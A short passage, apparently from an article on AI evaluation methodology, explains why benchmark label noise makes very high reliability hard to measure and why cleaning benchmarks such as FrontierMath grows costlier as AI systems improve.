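An evaluator could model the noise instead of removing it, but this requires many more tasks. Suppose the evaluator leaves the faulty tasks in and knows that they make up exactly 1% of the total. A flawless system then fails 1% of tasks, and a system with a 1% slip rate fails about 2%. Telling these apart, with a 5% risk of error in each direction, takes about 1,600 independent tasks, more than five times as many as the test with clean labels. In practice, the evaluator would learn the noise rate only by checking tasks, and could then repair the faulty ones.

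Cleaning benchmarks becomes harder as AI systems improve. Vendrow and colleagues could judge high-school mathematics themselves, but they expected more advanced tasks to require expensive experts. Epoch AI's June 2026 revision of FrontierMath corrected 123 problems in the three easier tiers alone and removed another five. Long tasks also require people to attempt them so that they can be timed. If a system's 99% horizon ever reached eight hours, one human attempt at each of 300 eight-hour tasks would take about 2,400 hours of skilled work, and checking the graders would take more.
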